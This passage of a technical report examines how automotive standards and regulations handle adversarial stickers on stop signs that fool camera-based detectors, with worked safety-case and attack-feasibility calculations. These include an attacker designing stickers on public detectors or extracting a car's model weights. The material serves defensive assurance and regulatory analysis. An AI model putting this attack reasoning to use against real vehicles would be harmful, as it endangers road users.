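ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the hazard analysis to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. If the vehicle drives itself, that team can follow ISO/TS 5083, which ISO published in April 2025 for cars, trucks and buses with level 3 or level 4 features. At level 4, unlike level 3, nobody has to be ready to take over, so the system must be able to bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself.

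The document covers a feature from definition through design, verification and validation to operation on the road. ISO exempts systems that were already in use or under development when it published the document. A driverless shuttle whose development began in 2024 is therefore exempt, even if it first carries passengers in 2027.

In *ISO/TS 5083 Has Landed*, Ward calls ISO/TS 5083 the first international engineering standard dedicated to the safety of automated driving systems. Ward's employer, HORIBA MIRA, led the British delegation to the working group and now sells training in the document. Ward thinks it fills a gap, because engineers originally developed ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 with human drivers in mind. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) says it extends ISO 26262 to vehicles whose driver is no longer the fallback, although the driver fully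 gives up that role only at level 4.

### How the safety case divides the claims

Under ISO's definition, the safety case must show that the vehicle "has been developed to achieve safety" for a given feature in a given environment. Motorway driving and automated parking are separate features, so a car that offers both needs an argument for each.

In ISO/TS 5083, safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from any cause, whereas ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 each cover only certain causes. A crash caused by an adversarial sticker therefore counts against the top-level safety claim, just as a crash in fog does.

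Clause 5.5.3 explains how the document supports a layered safety case. Its text is not public, but the definitions and the contents list show roughly how the claims divide:

| Layer | What the developer claims | Main clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | The vehicle is free from unreasonable risk when it uses the feature in its environment | 6.2 (risk acceptance criteria), 8 (validation) |
| Automated driving system | The system meets its safety requirements | 6.3 (safety requirements), 7.1 (design), 7.3 (verification) |
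| Parts of the system | Each part, such as a sign detector, meets its share of the requirements | 7.3.4 (an example of verifying elements) |
| Outside the system | Other people and organisations do what the design relies on | 7.2 (external design and assumptions), 7.4 (confirming them) |

An argument built with AMLAS or ISO/PAS 8800 would support the claims about parts that use machine learning. The outside layer includes user training, instructions for ambulance crews and the organisation of a robotaxi service. An automated driving system can also include equipment outside the vehicle, such as a map server.

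In a November 2024 draft, ISO defined verification as determining whether something meets its specified safety requirements. A detector can therefore pass verification without anyone testing it against stickers designed to fool it, if no requirement mentions them. Validation is broader and covers whether the vehicle's operation achieves safety in the intended environment. An assessor could reasonably ask whether that environment includes people who tamper with signs.

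### The 2019 industry paper

ISO/TS 5083 originated in a paper by eleven companies, including BMW, Volkswagen, Intel and Baidu. In *Safety First for Automated Driving*, Wood, Robbel and colleagues (2019) described how to develop and test level 3 and level 4 vehicles, and hoped to contribute to an industry-wide standard. Infineon, one of the eleven, described the paper as non-binding in its press release *Automotive and Mobility Industry Leaders Publish First-of-its-Kind Framework* (2019).

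The main text leaves deliberate manipulation to ISO/SAE 21434, which was still a draft at the time. Wood and colleagues write that safety deals with "passive adversaries", such as chance events in nature, and security with active ones, people who act with intent. Their example is the checksum, a short code that reveals whether data have changed. An ordinary checksum catches accidental damage, but an attacker who alters the data can calculate a new one, so security engineers use methods that depend on a secret. The distinction between safety and security resembles the one between average-case and worst-case robustness.

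The main defence against someone who deceives the sensors is sensor fusion, which combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner), so an attacker has to fool several devices at once. This would help against a patterned coat that hides a pedestrian from the camera, because lidar would still detect a body. It helps less with an altered stop sign, since lidar may detect a plate on a pole but the camera is usually the only sensor that can read it.

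An appendix on neural networks treats the same problem as a matter for safety engineers. Its example measures for judging a network's safety include robustness against perturbations "and, in particular, adversarial attacks". Wood and colleagues do not specify a size of attack or an acceptable error rate. They warn that compressing a network to fit the car's computer can considerably affect its robustness, so a developer should repeat any attack test on the compressed version.

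Adversarial perturbations appear again in a table of features that an object-detection dataset might cover, next to weather, lighting and occlusion. This treats them much like natural variation. Crafted images in a fixed dataset also become less useful when the model is retrained, because they were designed against the earlier version. The developer would then need to search for new ones.

### From technical report to specification

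ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems* (ISO/TR 4804, 2020) keeps much of the industry paper's structure and some of its opening sentences. According to the AI Standards Hub's catalogue entry, the report is meant to help users avoid unreasonable risk and cybersecurity-related threats. ISO withdrew it when ISO/TS 5083 replaced it.

Annex B of the report is about 12 pages long and has the same title as the 2019 appendix on neural networks. ISO probably reused much of the appendix, but the public preview ends before the annex, so it does not show whether ISO kept the reference to adversarial attacks.

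| | Industry paper (2019) | ISO/TR 4804 (2020) | ISO/TS 5083 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it set requirements? | No | No | Yes |
| Security in the title? | No | Yes | No |
| Guiding principles | Twelve, one of them security | "Safety and cybersecurity" | "Safety principles" |
| Security in the design chapters | A section on automotive cybersecurity | A subclause on ISO/SAE 21434 | No heading |
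| Security after release | Monitoring and updates | Monitoring and updates | Monitoring related to safety |
| Adversarial inputs | Robustness measure and dataset feature | Not public | A note on malicious changes to the driving environment; otherwise not public |

Security thus disappeared from the title and most of the headings in 2025, yet ISO lists "connections to cybersecurity concerns" among the main changes. Both make sense if the new document mostly links to a separate security process instead of describing one. The stated scope, which includes an outline of "cybersecurity considerations", also suggests this.

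### A definition that includes the sticker

The public sentence in ISO/TS 5083 most relevant to crafted inputs is a note to the definition of cybersecurity. ISO took the definition from ISO/SAE 21434, applied it to automated driving systems and replaced the note. The new note reads that cybersecurity "can include considerations of malicious modifications to the driving environment". A sticker designed to hide a stop sign is such a modification.

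ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 leave open whether an attack on a sign counts as a cybersecurity matter when nobody has touched the car's electronics, but under the note in ISO/TS 5083 it can. The note was already in the November 2024 draft, where ISO's editors deleted the note before it and kept this one.

But the word "can" creates no duty, and a definition takes effect only through the clauses that use the term. If a clause required developers to reduce cybersecurity risks to a reasonable level, an assessor could cite the note as grounds for counting stickers among those risks. The public text ends before any such clause.

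### Monitoring, and the link to ISO/SAE 21434

Clause 9.2.3, on cybersecurity monitoring related to the safety of automated driving systems, is the only numbered heading in ISO/TS 5083 that mentions cybersecurity. The clause takes up less than a page. It is under "General", while the "Requirements and recommendations" for operation are in clause 9.3. This suggests that 9.2.3 is explanatory and sets no requirements, though it could still contain a "shall".

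PlaxidityX's *New ISO/TS 5083 Safety Standard Highlights Linkage between Cybersecurity and Functional Safety* (March 2026) interprets the document more strictly. PlaxidityX sells security software to car makers, so it benefits if they believe they have many security duties, but the article refers to clauses that are not public. Three of its statements matter most here.

The claim that ISO/TS 5083 mandates the application of ISO/SAE 21434 is hard to reconcile with clause 2, which states that the document has no normative references. Under ISO's drafting rules, that clause must list any standard that developers have to follow in order to conform. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are not normative references either, so security is treated no worse than the subjects they cover. Clause 5.7 discusses how to apply related standards, and Annex C lists them, but that annex is informative.

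PlaxidityX also reports that 9.2.3 mandates continuous monitoring and that developers must coordinate it with the field monitoring in 9.3.1. Some duty of this kind is plausible, since 9.3 contains requirements. But monitoring would not necessarily reveal a sticker on a street sign, because the software the company recommends looks for intrusions and unauthorised commands on the vehicle's networks, and a sticker produces neither.

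The third statement would matter most for a safety case. According to PlaxidityX, developers must include the results of their TARA when they define acceptable risk. Clause 6.2 has its own requirements, so this may well be right. If so, a TARA that listed stickers on signs would affect the top layer of the safety case. However, a TARA rates how feasible an attack is, not how often it will happen, so a developer could not simply add its result to a limit such as crashes per million kilometres. The November 2024 draft also allowed qualitative criteria, which would be easier to combine with a TARA's results.

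Public accounts therefore suggest that ISO/TS 5083 has a link to the security process, probably with a duty to monitor and perhaps a duty to consider TARA results. None describes a requirement to argue that a perception model withstands crafted inputs. Ward mentions safe and secure automation in general but not attacks on perception. In a separate article with two HORIBA colleagues, Ward treated stickers on road signs as a security risk, which fits the definition in ISO/TS 5083.

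### Annex B and its status

Annex B, "Safety for artificial intelligence (AI) – Application to automated driving systems", applies the ISO/PAS 8800 approach to vehicles that drive themselves. It is about 17 pages long. ISO marks it as informative, so a developer can claim conformity with ISO/TS 5083 without following any of it.

The annex does not make ISO/PAS 8800 binding either, because ISO/TS 5083 has no normative references. A shuttle company could therefore conform to ISO/TS 5083 with a sign detector that nobody has assessed under ISO/PAS 8800, if it met the general requirements on design, verification and validation.

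Nothing public shows what Annex B contains about robustness. ISO mentions only "further considerations of artificial intelligence safety" compared with the 2020 report. If the annex kept the robustness measure from 2019, developers would have a reason, though not a duty, to test their systems with crafted inputs as part of their safety work.

An informative annex can still matter outside a conformity assessment, for instance if a customer's contract refers to it. PlaxidityX expects regulators and courts to treat ISO/TS 5083 as the state of the art when they approve vehicles or decide liability claims, but cites no case. If courts did, an injured passenger's lawyer could use a passage on adversarial attacks to show that the industry knew about the danger.

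Published criticism of ISO/TS 5083 is scarce, perhaps because few people outside the industry have read it. Pavlitska and colleagues come closest, but they object more to the state of the field than to this document. A year after it was published, they still saw a need for a systematic assessment of the risks from neural networks in driving perception, including the networks' lack of robustness. Their proposal to combine the safety and security analyses would also provide the TARA results that a safety case under ISO/TS 5083 may need.

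### A shuttle with eight stop signs

A hypothetical example shows how a sticker could affect such a safety case. A town runs level 4 shuttles on a fixed route with eight stop signs. The shuttles pass each sign 200 times a day, or 584,000 passes a year in total. The operator's risk acceptance criterion is at most one missed stop per million passes, or about 0.58 a year.

The sign detector misses an ordinary stop sign on one pass in 1,000. The shuttle also stops wherever its map shows a stop sign, but this map-based stop fails on one pass in 2,000, for instance because the shuttle misjudges its position. If the two fail independently, the shuttle misses one stop in 2 million, or about 0.29 a year, which is half of what the criterion allows.

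If someone puts a sticker on one sign that makes the detector miss it every time, the shuttle has to rely on the map alone there and misses the stop on one pass in 2,000. The safety case could address this in several places.

The developer could write a safety requirement under clause 6.3 that the system shall stop at every stop sign on the route, even if a sticker of up to a stated size hides the sign from the detector. Verification would then have to cover this requirement, which the developer could meet with a detector that resists such stickers or with a better map check. The requirement is the most direct place for an argument about adversarial robustness, because the maximum sticker size restricts what the attacker can do.

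Alternatively, the developer could rely on an external assumption under clause 7.2, such as that the town inspects its signs weekly and removes any stickers. Clause 7.4 covers confirming such assumptions, so an assessor could ask for the inspection records. With weekly inspections, stickers that appear at random times stay up for three and a half days on average.

Operational monitoring under clause 9 could detect the attack much sooner. The shuttle reports a miss whenever the detector fails to detect a stop sign that is on the map. After three misses in a row at the same sign, the operator stops the service on that street until someone has inspected the sign. If the sign is ordinary and errors are independent, the probability of missing it on three given consecutive passes is one in a billion. Low sun can also cause several misses in a row, so an alarm is a reason to inspect the sign, not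 proof of an attack.

The table compares the measures. The last column shows how many attacks a year the operator could tolerate before using up the remaining 0.29 missed stops.

| Measure, in addition to the map | Passes while the sticker is up | Expected missed stops per attack | Tolerable attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly inspection | 700 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Daily inspection | 100 | 0.05 | 5 |
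| Alarm after three misses | 3 | 0.0015 | 194 |

Weekly inspection is not enough even if there is only one attack a year. The average also understates the risk, because an attacker who knows the schedule can put up the sticker just after an inspection. The sign then stays altered for a full week, and the expected number of missed stops doubles to 0.7.

The alarm looks excellent, but like the map check it fails at a temporary stop sign missing from the map. For such signs the developer needs either a detector that withstands the sticker or another external assumption, such as that workers add every temporary sign to the map before putting it up.

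### Whether leaving the sticker out is a defect

If the shuttle's safety case included none of these measures and did not address tampering, the developer might defend the omission by limiting the operational design domain to roads with unaltered signs. The definition in the November 2024 draft allows limits on road characteristics. But a level 4 system has to respond when it leaves its operational design domain, and a shuttle that does not detect the sticker cannot tell that it has left. ISO also noted in the draft that the intended environment for validation can differ from the operational design domain, so an assessor could ask about altered signs even if the developer had excluded them.

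Omitting the sticker would weaken the argument, because the top claim is that the shuttle is free from unreasonable risk in its environment, and researchers have publicly demonstrated attacks on stop signs since 2017. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* uses Assurance 2.0, a method in which a reviewer can record such a gap as a "defeater", meaning a reason to doubt a claim. The developer then has to answer the defeater or openly accept the remaining risk. Here the defeater would be that someone may have altered the sign to deceive the detector.

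It is less certain that the omission also breaches ISO/TS 5083. An assessor would have to identify a requirement that the developer had failed to meet, and nothing in the public text requires a claim about crafted inputs. PlaxidityX describes the best candidate, a requirement to include TARA results in the risk acceptance criteria, but an assessor could rely on it only if the shuttle's security team had listed the sticker in its TARA.

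## ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155: what the cybersecurity process does with a crafted input

If a safety team leaves the altered stop sign to its security colleagues, the security team will normally follow ISO/SAE 21434. In many countries the manufacturer must also satisfy UN Regulation 155 before it can sell the car. Both rely on a risk assessment, so leaving the problem to security works only if someone includes the sticker in that assessment, rates its risk high enough to act on, and gives the safety team a result it can use.

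### A TARA in seven steps

ISO/SAE set out the methods for a TARA in clause 15, which only licence holders can read in full. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) and Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, describe the same sequence of steps. For a car that reads stop signs with a camera, the steps could run as follows:

1. The analyst identifies assets, meaning objects of value, and the properties worth protecting. Here the asset is the detector's output and the property is its integrity. The analyst also describes a damage scenario: the car enters a junction without stopping and hits a cyclist.
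2. A threat scenario explains how the property could be compromised. Someone causes the detector to report no sign where there is one.
3. The analyst rates the impact of the damage scenario on safety, finances, operation and privacy, from negligible to severe. The collision could kill the cyclist, so the safety impact is severe.
4. An attack path lists the attacker's actions: design a pattern, print it and stick it on the sign. A second path leads to the same result through the car's network, where the attacker deletes the detector's messages.
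5. Each path receives a feasibility rating from very low to high. If several paths lead to one threat scenario, the standard's example takes the highest rating.
6. Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5.
7. The developer decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk. Reducing it leads to a cybersecurity goal, such as "the car stops at stop signs that carry stickers".

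Pavlitska and colleagues take a similar case through all the steps of a TARA. In their example, a sticker on a vehicle makes a neural network see an empty road. They rate the impact as high, the feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get physically close, and the resulting risk as high. To treat the risk, they propose adversarial training and better robustness to physical changes. A TARA can therefore deal with a crafted input if the analyst thinks of one.

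### A feasibility score for the sticker

Pavlitska and colleagues justify each feasibility rating with a short phrase. ISO/SAE leave the method to the developer but give three examples in Annex G. The most detailed one adds up points for five factors, and a higher total means a harder attack. Breier and Hou list the example values:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Time | up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
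| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Access (window of opportunity) | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

Up to 13 points mean high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

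Suppose a machine-learning expert wants to hide stop signs from one popular car model. The attacker uses detectors that anyone can download to design stickers, then tests them with a rented car. This takes three weeks (4 points) and expert skill (6), but only public knowledge (0). The sign stands in the street day and night, and the attacker needs a few minutes unobserved, so access is easy (1). A laptop and a printer are standard equipment (0).

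The total is 11, so the feasibility is high. In the standard's example matrix, as described in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025), high feasibility and severe impact, the most serious rating, give the maximum risk value of 5. If the impact stays severe, the value falls by one for each step down in feasibility, to 2 at very low.

Analysts assign the levels by judgement, and 11 is close to a boundary. An analyst who considered access moderate would add three points, which would change the rating to medium. But the need to be near the target cannot produce a medium rating on its own, because even difficult access adds only 10 points.

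### If the attacker needs the model's weights

Designing a sticker is easier with the weights, the parameters that the detector learned in training, because the attacker can then run the search on the car's own model. Manufacturers usually keep them secret. The next table compares five attackers, all of whom could cause the same severe damage:

| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Access | Equipment | Total | Feasibility | Risk |
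|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designs a sticker on public detectors | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 | High | 5 |
| Needs the weights from an insider | 4 | 6 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 22 | Low | 3 |
| Extracts the weights from a car and designs a sticker within a month | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 15 | Medium | 4 |
| Does the same in two months | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 28 | Very low | 2 |
| Prints a published design that works on this car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | High | 5 |

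Requiring the attacker to know strictly confidential weights adds 11 points and lowers the attack's feasibility from high to low. If the analyst classed the weights as only confidential, the total would be 18 and the feasibility medium.

ud din and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, found a similar difference for another kind of attack. They compared two ways of falsifying lane-keeping data on a car's internal network. One attacker knew the vehicle's dynamics and the design of its monitoring, while the other learned everything from recorded traffic. The second attack did comparable damage but scored 13 points less, which raised its feasibility from low to high.

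The two extraction rows follow Breier and Hou in rating knowledge as public if an attacker can extract it from a unit bought on the parts market. Breier and Hou cite a study in which attackers copied a control unit's complete firmware in about three days by disturbing its supply voltage. Extracting a detector's weights may be harder, but the attacker needs to succeed only once for all cars running the same detector model. The elapsed-time score's jump from 4 to 17 points after the first month affects the total more than the extraction equipment does.

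Because the easiest attack path determines the rating, keeping the weights secret lowers the risk only if attackers without them fail. Wang and colleagues' tests on production cars suggest that they often do, since most published attack designs had no effect. An analyst could cite such results and assume that an expert needs three months to find a working sticker. The first row would then total 24, with low feasibility and a risk value of 3.

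That lower rating no longer holds if someone posts a working design online. The last row then applies, and the total falls to 1 although the car has not changed. Breier and Hou recommend rating hardware attacks from the start for a follower who copies a published design, unless evidence shows that every unit requires fresh work. The argument is even stronger for stickers, since a follower needs only a printer.

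### A rating that assumes a measurement

The time an expert needs to find a sticker that fools the detector depends on the detector's robustness. An analyst who enters "up to six months" is therefore making a claim about that robustness, whether or not anyone has tested it. Breier and Hou make this point about hardware, where an analyst who rates attack feasibility as "very low" is claiming strong resistance that perhaps no one has checked.

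Breier and Hou propose giving no credit for resistance to an attack until there is evidence of it. How much evidence a developer needs depends on the impact and on whether the attack scales to other units. If the impact is major or severe and the attack scales, the developer must demonstrate the resistance by test. A sticker design that works on every car of a type would meet both conditions. Breier and Hou wrote the rule for attacks on chips and debug ports, but a security team that also applied it to perception models would have to test the detector before rating the sticker attack as difficult.

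The other two example methods in ISO/SAE 21434 would avoid the issue for the wrong reason. One considers only the attack vector and rates network attacks high, adjacent ones medium, local ones low and physical ones very low. The other adds more metrics, but Breier and Hou calculate that it also rates every physical attack very low. If the sticker counts as a physical attack, both methods give it a risk value of 2, compared with 5 in the first row of the table.

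The category "physical" is also doubtful. In the scoring system these terms come from, it means that the attacker touches or manipulates the vulnerable component, whereas the person with the sticker touches only the sign.

### Whether the camera's view is an interface

The difficulty with the attack vector comes from a larger question about scope. ISO/SAE 21434 applies to a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, "including their components and interfaces", but does not define "interface". A USB port is clearly an interface, but the sticker's designer connects nothing to the car, sends it no data and breaks no access control. Whether the attack uses an interface therefore depends on how broadly one reads the word.

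Several points support a broad reading. A camera brings outside information into the car's electronics, as a USB port does, and the car acts on it. ISO/SAE 21434 also describes an item, meaning the components that implement a vehicle function, as interacting with its operational environment. It defines a weakness as a "defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour", and a vulnerability as a weakness that an attacker can exploit. A detector's sensitivity to small patterns fits both definitions, and neither mentions unauthorised access.

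Researchers often regard crafted inputs as a cybersecurity problem. Pavlitska and colleagues treat the integrity of sensor data as an asset that an attacker can compromise by placing a crafted object in the scene. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025), a survey of attacks on cars, lists misclassified traffic signs among the effects of adversarial attacks on perception. The note in ISO/TS 5083 about malicious changes to the driving environment is consistent with this view.

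A narrow reading of the scope can start from clause 4 of ISO/SAE 21434, which describes the analysis as covering the damage from a compromise of the vehicle's electronic systems. When the attack is a sticker on a sign, it is hard to identify anything in those systems that has been compromised. Clause 4 also puts systems external to the vehicle out of scope, although developers may consider them. UN Regulation 155 supports a narrow reading too, since it uses "external interfaces" for USB ports and the diagnostic socket and lists sensors elsewhere.

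The exclusion of external systems is the weakest of these points. ISO/SAE's example is a back-end server, and a developer who does not have to secure the server must still consider what false data from it could do to the car. By the same reasoning, the road authority would be responsible for the sign, and the developer for how the car reacts to it. The claim that nothing in the car has been compromised is harder to answer, because a threat scenario by definition compromises a property of an asset. An analyst can avoid this problem by choosing the detector's output as the asset, since that output is wrong when it omits a stop sign.

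The definitions thus permit a developer to include the sticker but do not require the choice of an asset that would bring the attack into the analysis. A team that lists the camera's data link, the stored weights and the software as its assets could protect all three without considering the sticker on the sign.

If the team does include it, part of the solution may lie outside the car. The cybersecurity concept in ISO/SAE 21434 contains requirements on the operational environment as well as on the item, so a developer could record there that a town has to inspect its signs, but the standard does not oblige the town to do so. An older British specification, BSI PAS 11281 (2018), considers a wider range of parties. Slides from the security company NCC Group (2025) count local authorities and the national road operator as part of the specification's broader ecosystem.

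### What the safety team gets back

If the security team has included the sticker and given it a risk value of 5, the safety team still lacks the detector's error rate under the worst sticker of a stated size, which a robustness argument needs. Two detectors can have the same risk value even if the best sticker an expert can design in three weeks hides the sign from one on 30% of approaches and from the other on 95%.

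The risk value also does not reflect some defences. ud din and Ahmed gave their attack and four conventional ones the same maximum value. Yet the car's monitors raised an alarm less than 2.4% of the time under their attack, against 66% to 100% for the conventional attacks. They propose a second risk figure that takes measured detection into account. For stickers, the equivalent figure would reflect how often a map check catches a missing sign.

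What happens next depends on the treatment decision:

| Decision | Example | Evidence for the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | The car does not rely on the camera for stop signs | A design change that removes the claim about the detector |
| Reduce | A goal that the car stops at signs with stickers | Tests, if the team plans suitable ones |
| Share | A contract makes the detector's supplier responsible | Whatever the contract requires |
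| Retain | A statement that towns remove stickers quickly | A justification, with no test of the detector |

The second row can lead to a real robustness test. ISO/SAE 21434 requires validation of the cybersecurity goals at vehicle level, and defines penetration testing as imitating real attacks to find ways of compromising a goal. A tester could therefore drive the car towards signs with stickers designed to fool its detector. But the public definitions don't set a sticker size or an acceptable error rate, so the goal must specify both before the result can support a worst-case claim.

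Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, tried to measure such risks directly for machine-learning models in autonomous vehicles, using indicators for the extent of the damage and the attacker's effort. They concluded that no single value can represent the effort, and that four separate values must be interpreted individually. A developer who passed on such measurements would give the safety team much more information than a number from 1 to 5, but the team would still have to state which changes the attacker could make.

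ISO/SAE 21434 requires an organisation to identify the disciplines that interact with cybersecurity and maintain communication channels with them (RQ-05-05). One example given is the exchange of threat scenarios and hazard information, which is needed in the sticker case. A note lists functional safety as one of these disciplines, but not SOTIF or AI safety. A company could satisfy the requirement with regular meetings between its security and functional safety teams, even if the engineers who train the detector attended none of them.

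### Assurance levels, attack targets and testing guidance

The joint ISO and SAE working group has been developing two documents to supplement ISO/SAE 21434. ISO/SAE PAS 8475 covers cybersecurity assurance levels (CAL) and targeted attack feasibility (TAF). ISO/SAE TR 8477 covers verification and validation.

A CAL determines how thoroughly a team carries out its cybersecurity activities. Wooderson's *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025) explains that the team derives the CAL from the impact and the attack vector, and that the requirements inherit it from the cybersecurity goal. The 2021 standard gives an example with four levels. GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025) reports that the draft reduced them to three: basic, intermediate and advanced.

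Because the CAL depends on the attack vector, the sticker attack may again receive a low level. Breier and Hou note that in the 2021 example, a physical attack receives CAL2 if its impact is severe and CAL1 if its impact is major. The level affects who checks the work. In *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*, Wooderson (2025) proposes requiring a cybersecurity assessment only from the second level upwards.

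The draft's examples of verification activities include penetration testing, fuzz testing and static analysis, but not a search for crafted inputs to a trained model. Fuzz testing finds crashes well by feeding a program large numbers of random or malformed inputs. However, testing a model with random stickers would reveal little about how it responds to the most harmful one.

A TAF is closer to a robustness requirement because it states how feasible an attack should be once the developer has added protection. If a customer asks a supplier for a TAF of "low" for the sticker, the attack must score at least 20 points. An expert with public knowledge, easy access and standard equipment accounts for 7 of them. The other 13 must come from time, and on the example scale only a search of more than a month scores that many.

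The requirement then is that an expert working from public information should need more than a month to find a working sticker. A supplier could test this by hiring a team of experts and giving them a month to try. The detector would fail if they found one. Otherwise, the result would still be weaker than a bound on the error rate, and it would no longer hold once a working design appeared online.

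TAF will probably not be binding, because the working group expected in December 2025 to place it in an informative annex, according to Wooderson. Wooderson had expected PAS 8475 to be published in the first quarter of 2026, but DIN's *Road vehicles* (2026) lists it as a draft in its July 2026 edition, and Breier and Hou described it in October 2026 as under publication.

TR 8477 is intended to give non-binding guidance on verification and validation, describing objectives rather than particular solutions. Wooderson calls ISO/SAE 21434's requirements in this area "very high-level". In December 2025 the working group was preparing the draft for a ballot and expected to publish it in the first quarter of 2026. Testing perception models against crafted inputs would fit the report's subject, but Wooderson's outline does not mention such testing.

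### UN Regulation 155

Unlike ISO/SAE 21434, UN Regulation 155 is a condition for type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle type. *UN Regulation No. 155* (UNECE, 2025) requires a manufacturer to have a certified cybersecurity management system and to carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment for each vehicle type. Vehicle regulations from UNECE, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, also apply in countries outside Europe.

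Under paragraph 7.3.3, the manufacturer shall consider every threat in Part A of Annex 5 "as well as any other relevant risk". The annex does not mention adversarial examples, cameras or road signs. Four entries come near to the sticker:

| Entry | Threat | Mitigation in Annex 5 | How it fits a sticker on a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Spoofed messages, such as false satellite positioning signals | Verify the authenticity and integrity of messages | A painted sign has no digital signature to verify |
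| 6.1 | Accepting information from an untrusted source | The same | The words fit, but the entry concerns communication channels |
| 16.3 | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | A camera is a sensor, but nobody accesses it remotely |
| 32.1 | Manipulation of the information a sensor collects | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | The closest match, but there is no access to prevent |

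UNECE's example for entry 32.1 is someone using a magnet to tamper with a gearbox sensor. The sensor correctly reports the magnetic field it measures, just as the camera correctly records the altered sign. The example therefore weakens the argument that an attack must corrupt data inside the electronics. Unlike someone putting a sticker on a sign, the person with the magnet has to reach a part of the car. That difference may matter, since the entry's heading is "Physical manipulation of systems can enable an attack".

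A better defence is to compare data from different sources. UNECE suggests this for the falsification of driving data such as mileage, but it can also help when someone manipulates a sensor. Checking the detector against a map applies the same idea.

Whether the regulation covers the sticker therefore depends on whether the sticker is a "relevant risk". A manufacturer could argue that it is not, because UNECE defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". An approval authority could reply that researchers have fooled production cars this way and that the consequences can be fatal. If the authority prevails, the manufacturer must protect the vehicle against the risk, use another suitable mitigation if those in the annex do not fit, and carry out sufficient tests before approval.

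The choice of rating method also has legal consequences, because the authority has to test a sample of the manufacturer's security measures, focusing on risks that the manufacturer's own assessment rates as high. A sticker with a risk value of 5 would be an obvious candidate for testing, but the same sticker could easily be left out of the sample if it were rated by attack vector.

The regulation continues to apply after sale. Manufacturers must monitor for attacks and report at least once a year, including on new kinds of attack. A series of altered signs that made one model miss junctions would belong in that report if it counted as a cyber-attack. UNECE cites ISO/SAE 21434, ISO 26262 and the predecessor of ISO 21448 as examples of the risk assessment knowledge that authorities' staff need, so those staff should be able to recognise the overlap with safety.

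Recent work on the regulation has concentrated on other subjects. *UN R155* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a July 2026 proposal on vehicles that another company converts after the original approval.

### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

A second UN regulation could bring the sticker into type approval through the safety case. In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved rules for automated driving systems, including a draft UN Regulation No. 185. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as the first global regulations of their kind. In its notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object. The regulation will be adopted and enter into force unless more than a fifth of them object by the end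 of January 2027.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reproduces reports from the sessions where officials discussed the text. The rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks. An omission from the safety case would therefore be a matter for the approval authority, whose officials could hear the argument about the shuttle and its eight stop signs and refuse approval.

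The session reports mention no provision on crafted inputs, but officials did consider cybersecurity separately. The United Kingdom proposed draft provisions on cyber security and software updates in October 2025 (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2025). In April 2026 the UN group responsible for Regulation 155 reviewed the cyber and software requirements in the parallel global technical regulation (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). If the final regulation leaves cybersecurity to Regulation 155, the question of whether a sticker is a "relevant risk" will arise again under that regulation.

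### The EU AI Act and its exception for vehicles

In February 2021, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*. They treated stickers on stop signs and paint on the road as attacks on a car's AI. Their recommendations, which were not binding, included systematic security checks of models and data throughout their lifecycle.

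The EU AI Act of 2024 has wording on adversarial inputs that the vehicle standards lack. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, this must include measures against inputs designed to make a model err, which the Act calls "adversarial examples or model evasion". In those cases, a developer could not satisfy the article with evidence about rain and fog alone. The article does not specify how large a change to an input the model must withstand or how often it may fail.

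However, Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI from most of the EU AI Act when it is in a product covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I, which include the EU's two main vehicle regulations, 2018/858 and 2019/2144. A car maker whose detector falls under type approval therefore has no direct duty under Article 15, although Pavlitska and colleagues list automated driving among the high-risk applications for which the Act mandates robustness.

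The AI Act applies indirectly. Articles 107 and 109 amend the two vehicle regulations so that the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, into account when it adopts certain detailed rules about AI safety components. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, is one set of rules made under Regulation 2019/2144. The Commission first adopted it two years before the AI Act. A future amendment could make resistance to crafted inputs a condition of approval, but the Commission only has to take Article 15 into account, so it can decide how much of it to carry over.

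## Experiments on whether robustness to natural variation protects against crafted inputs

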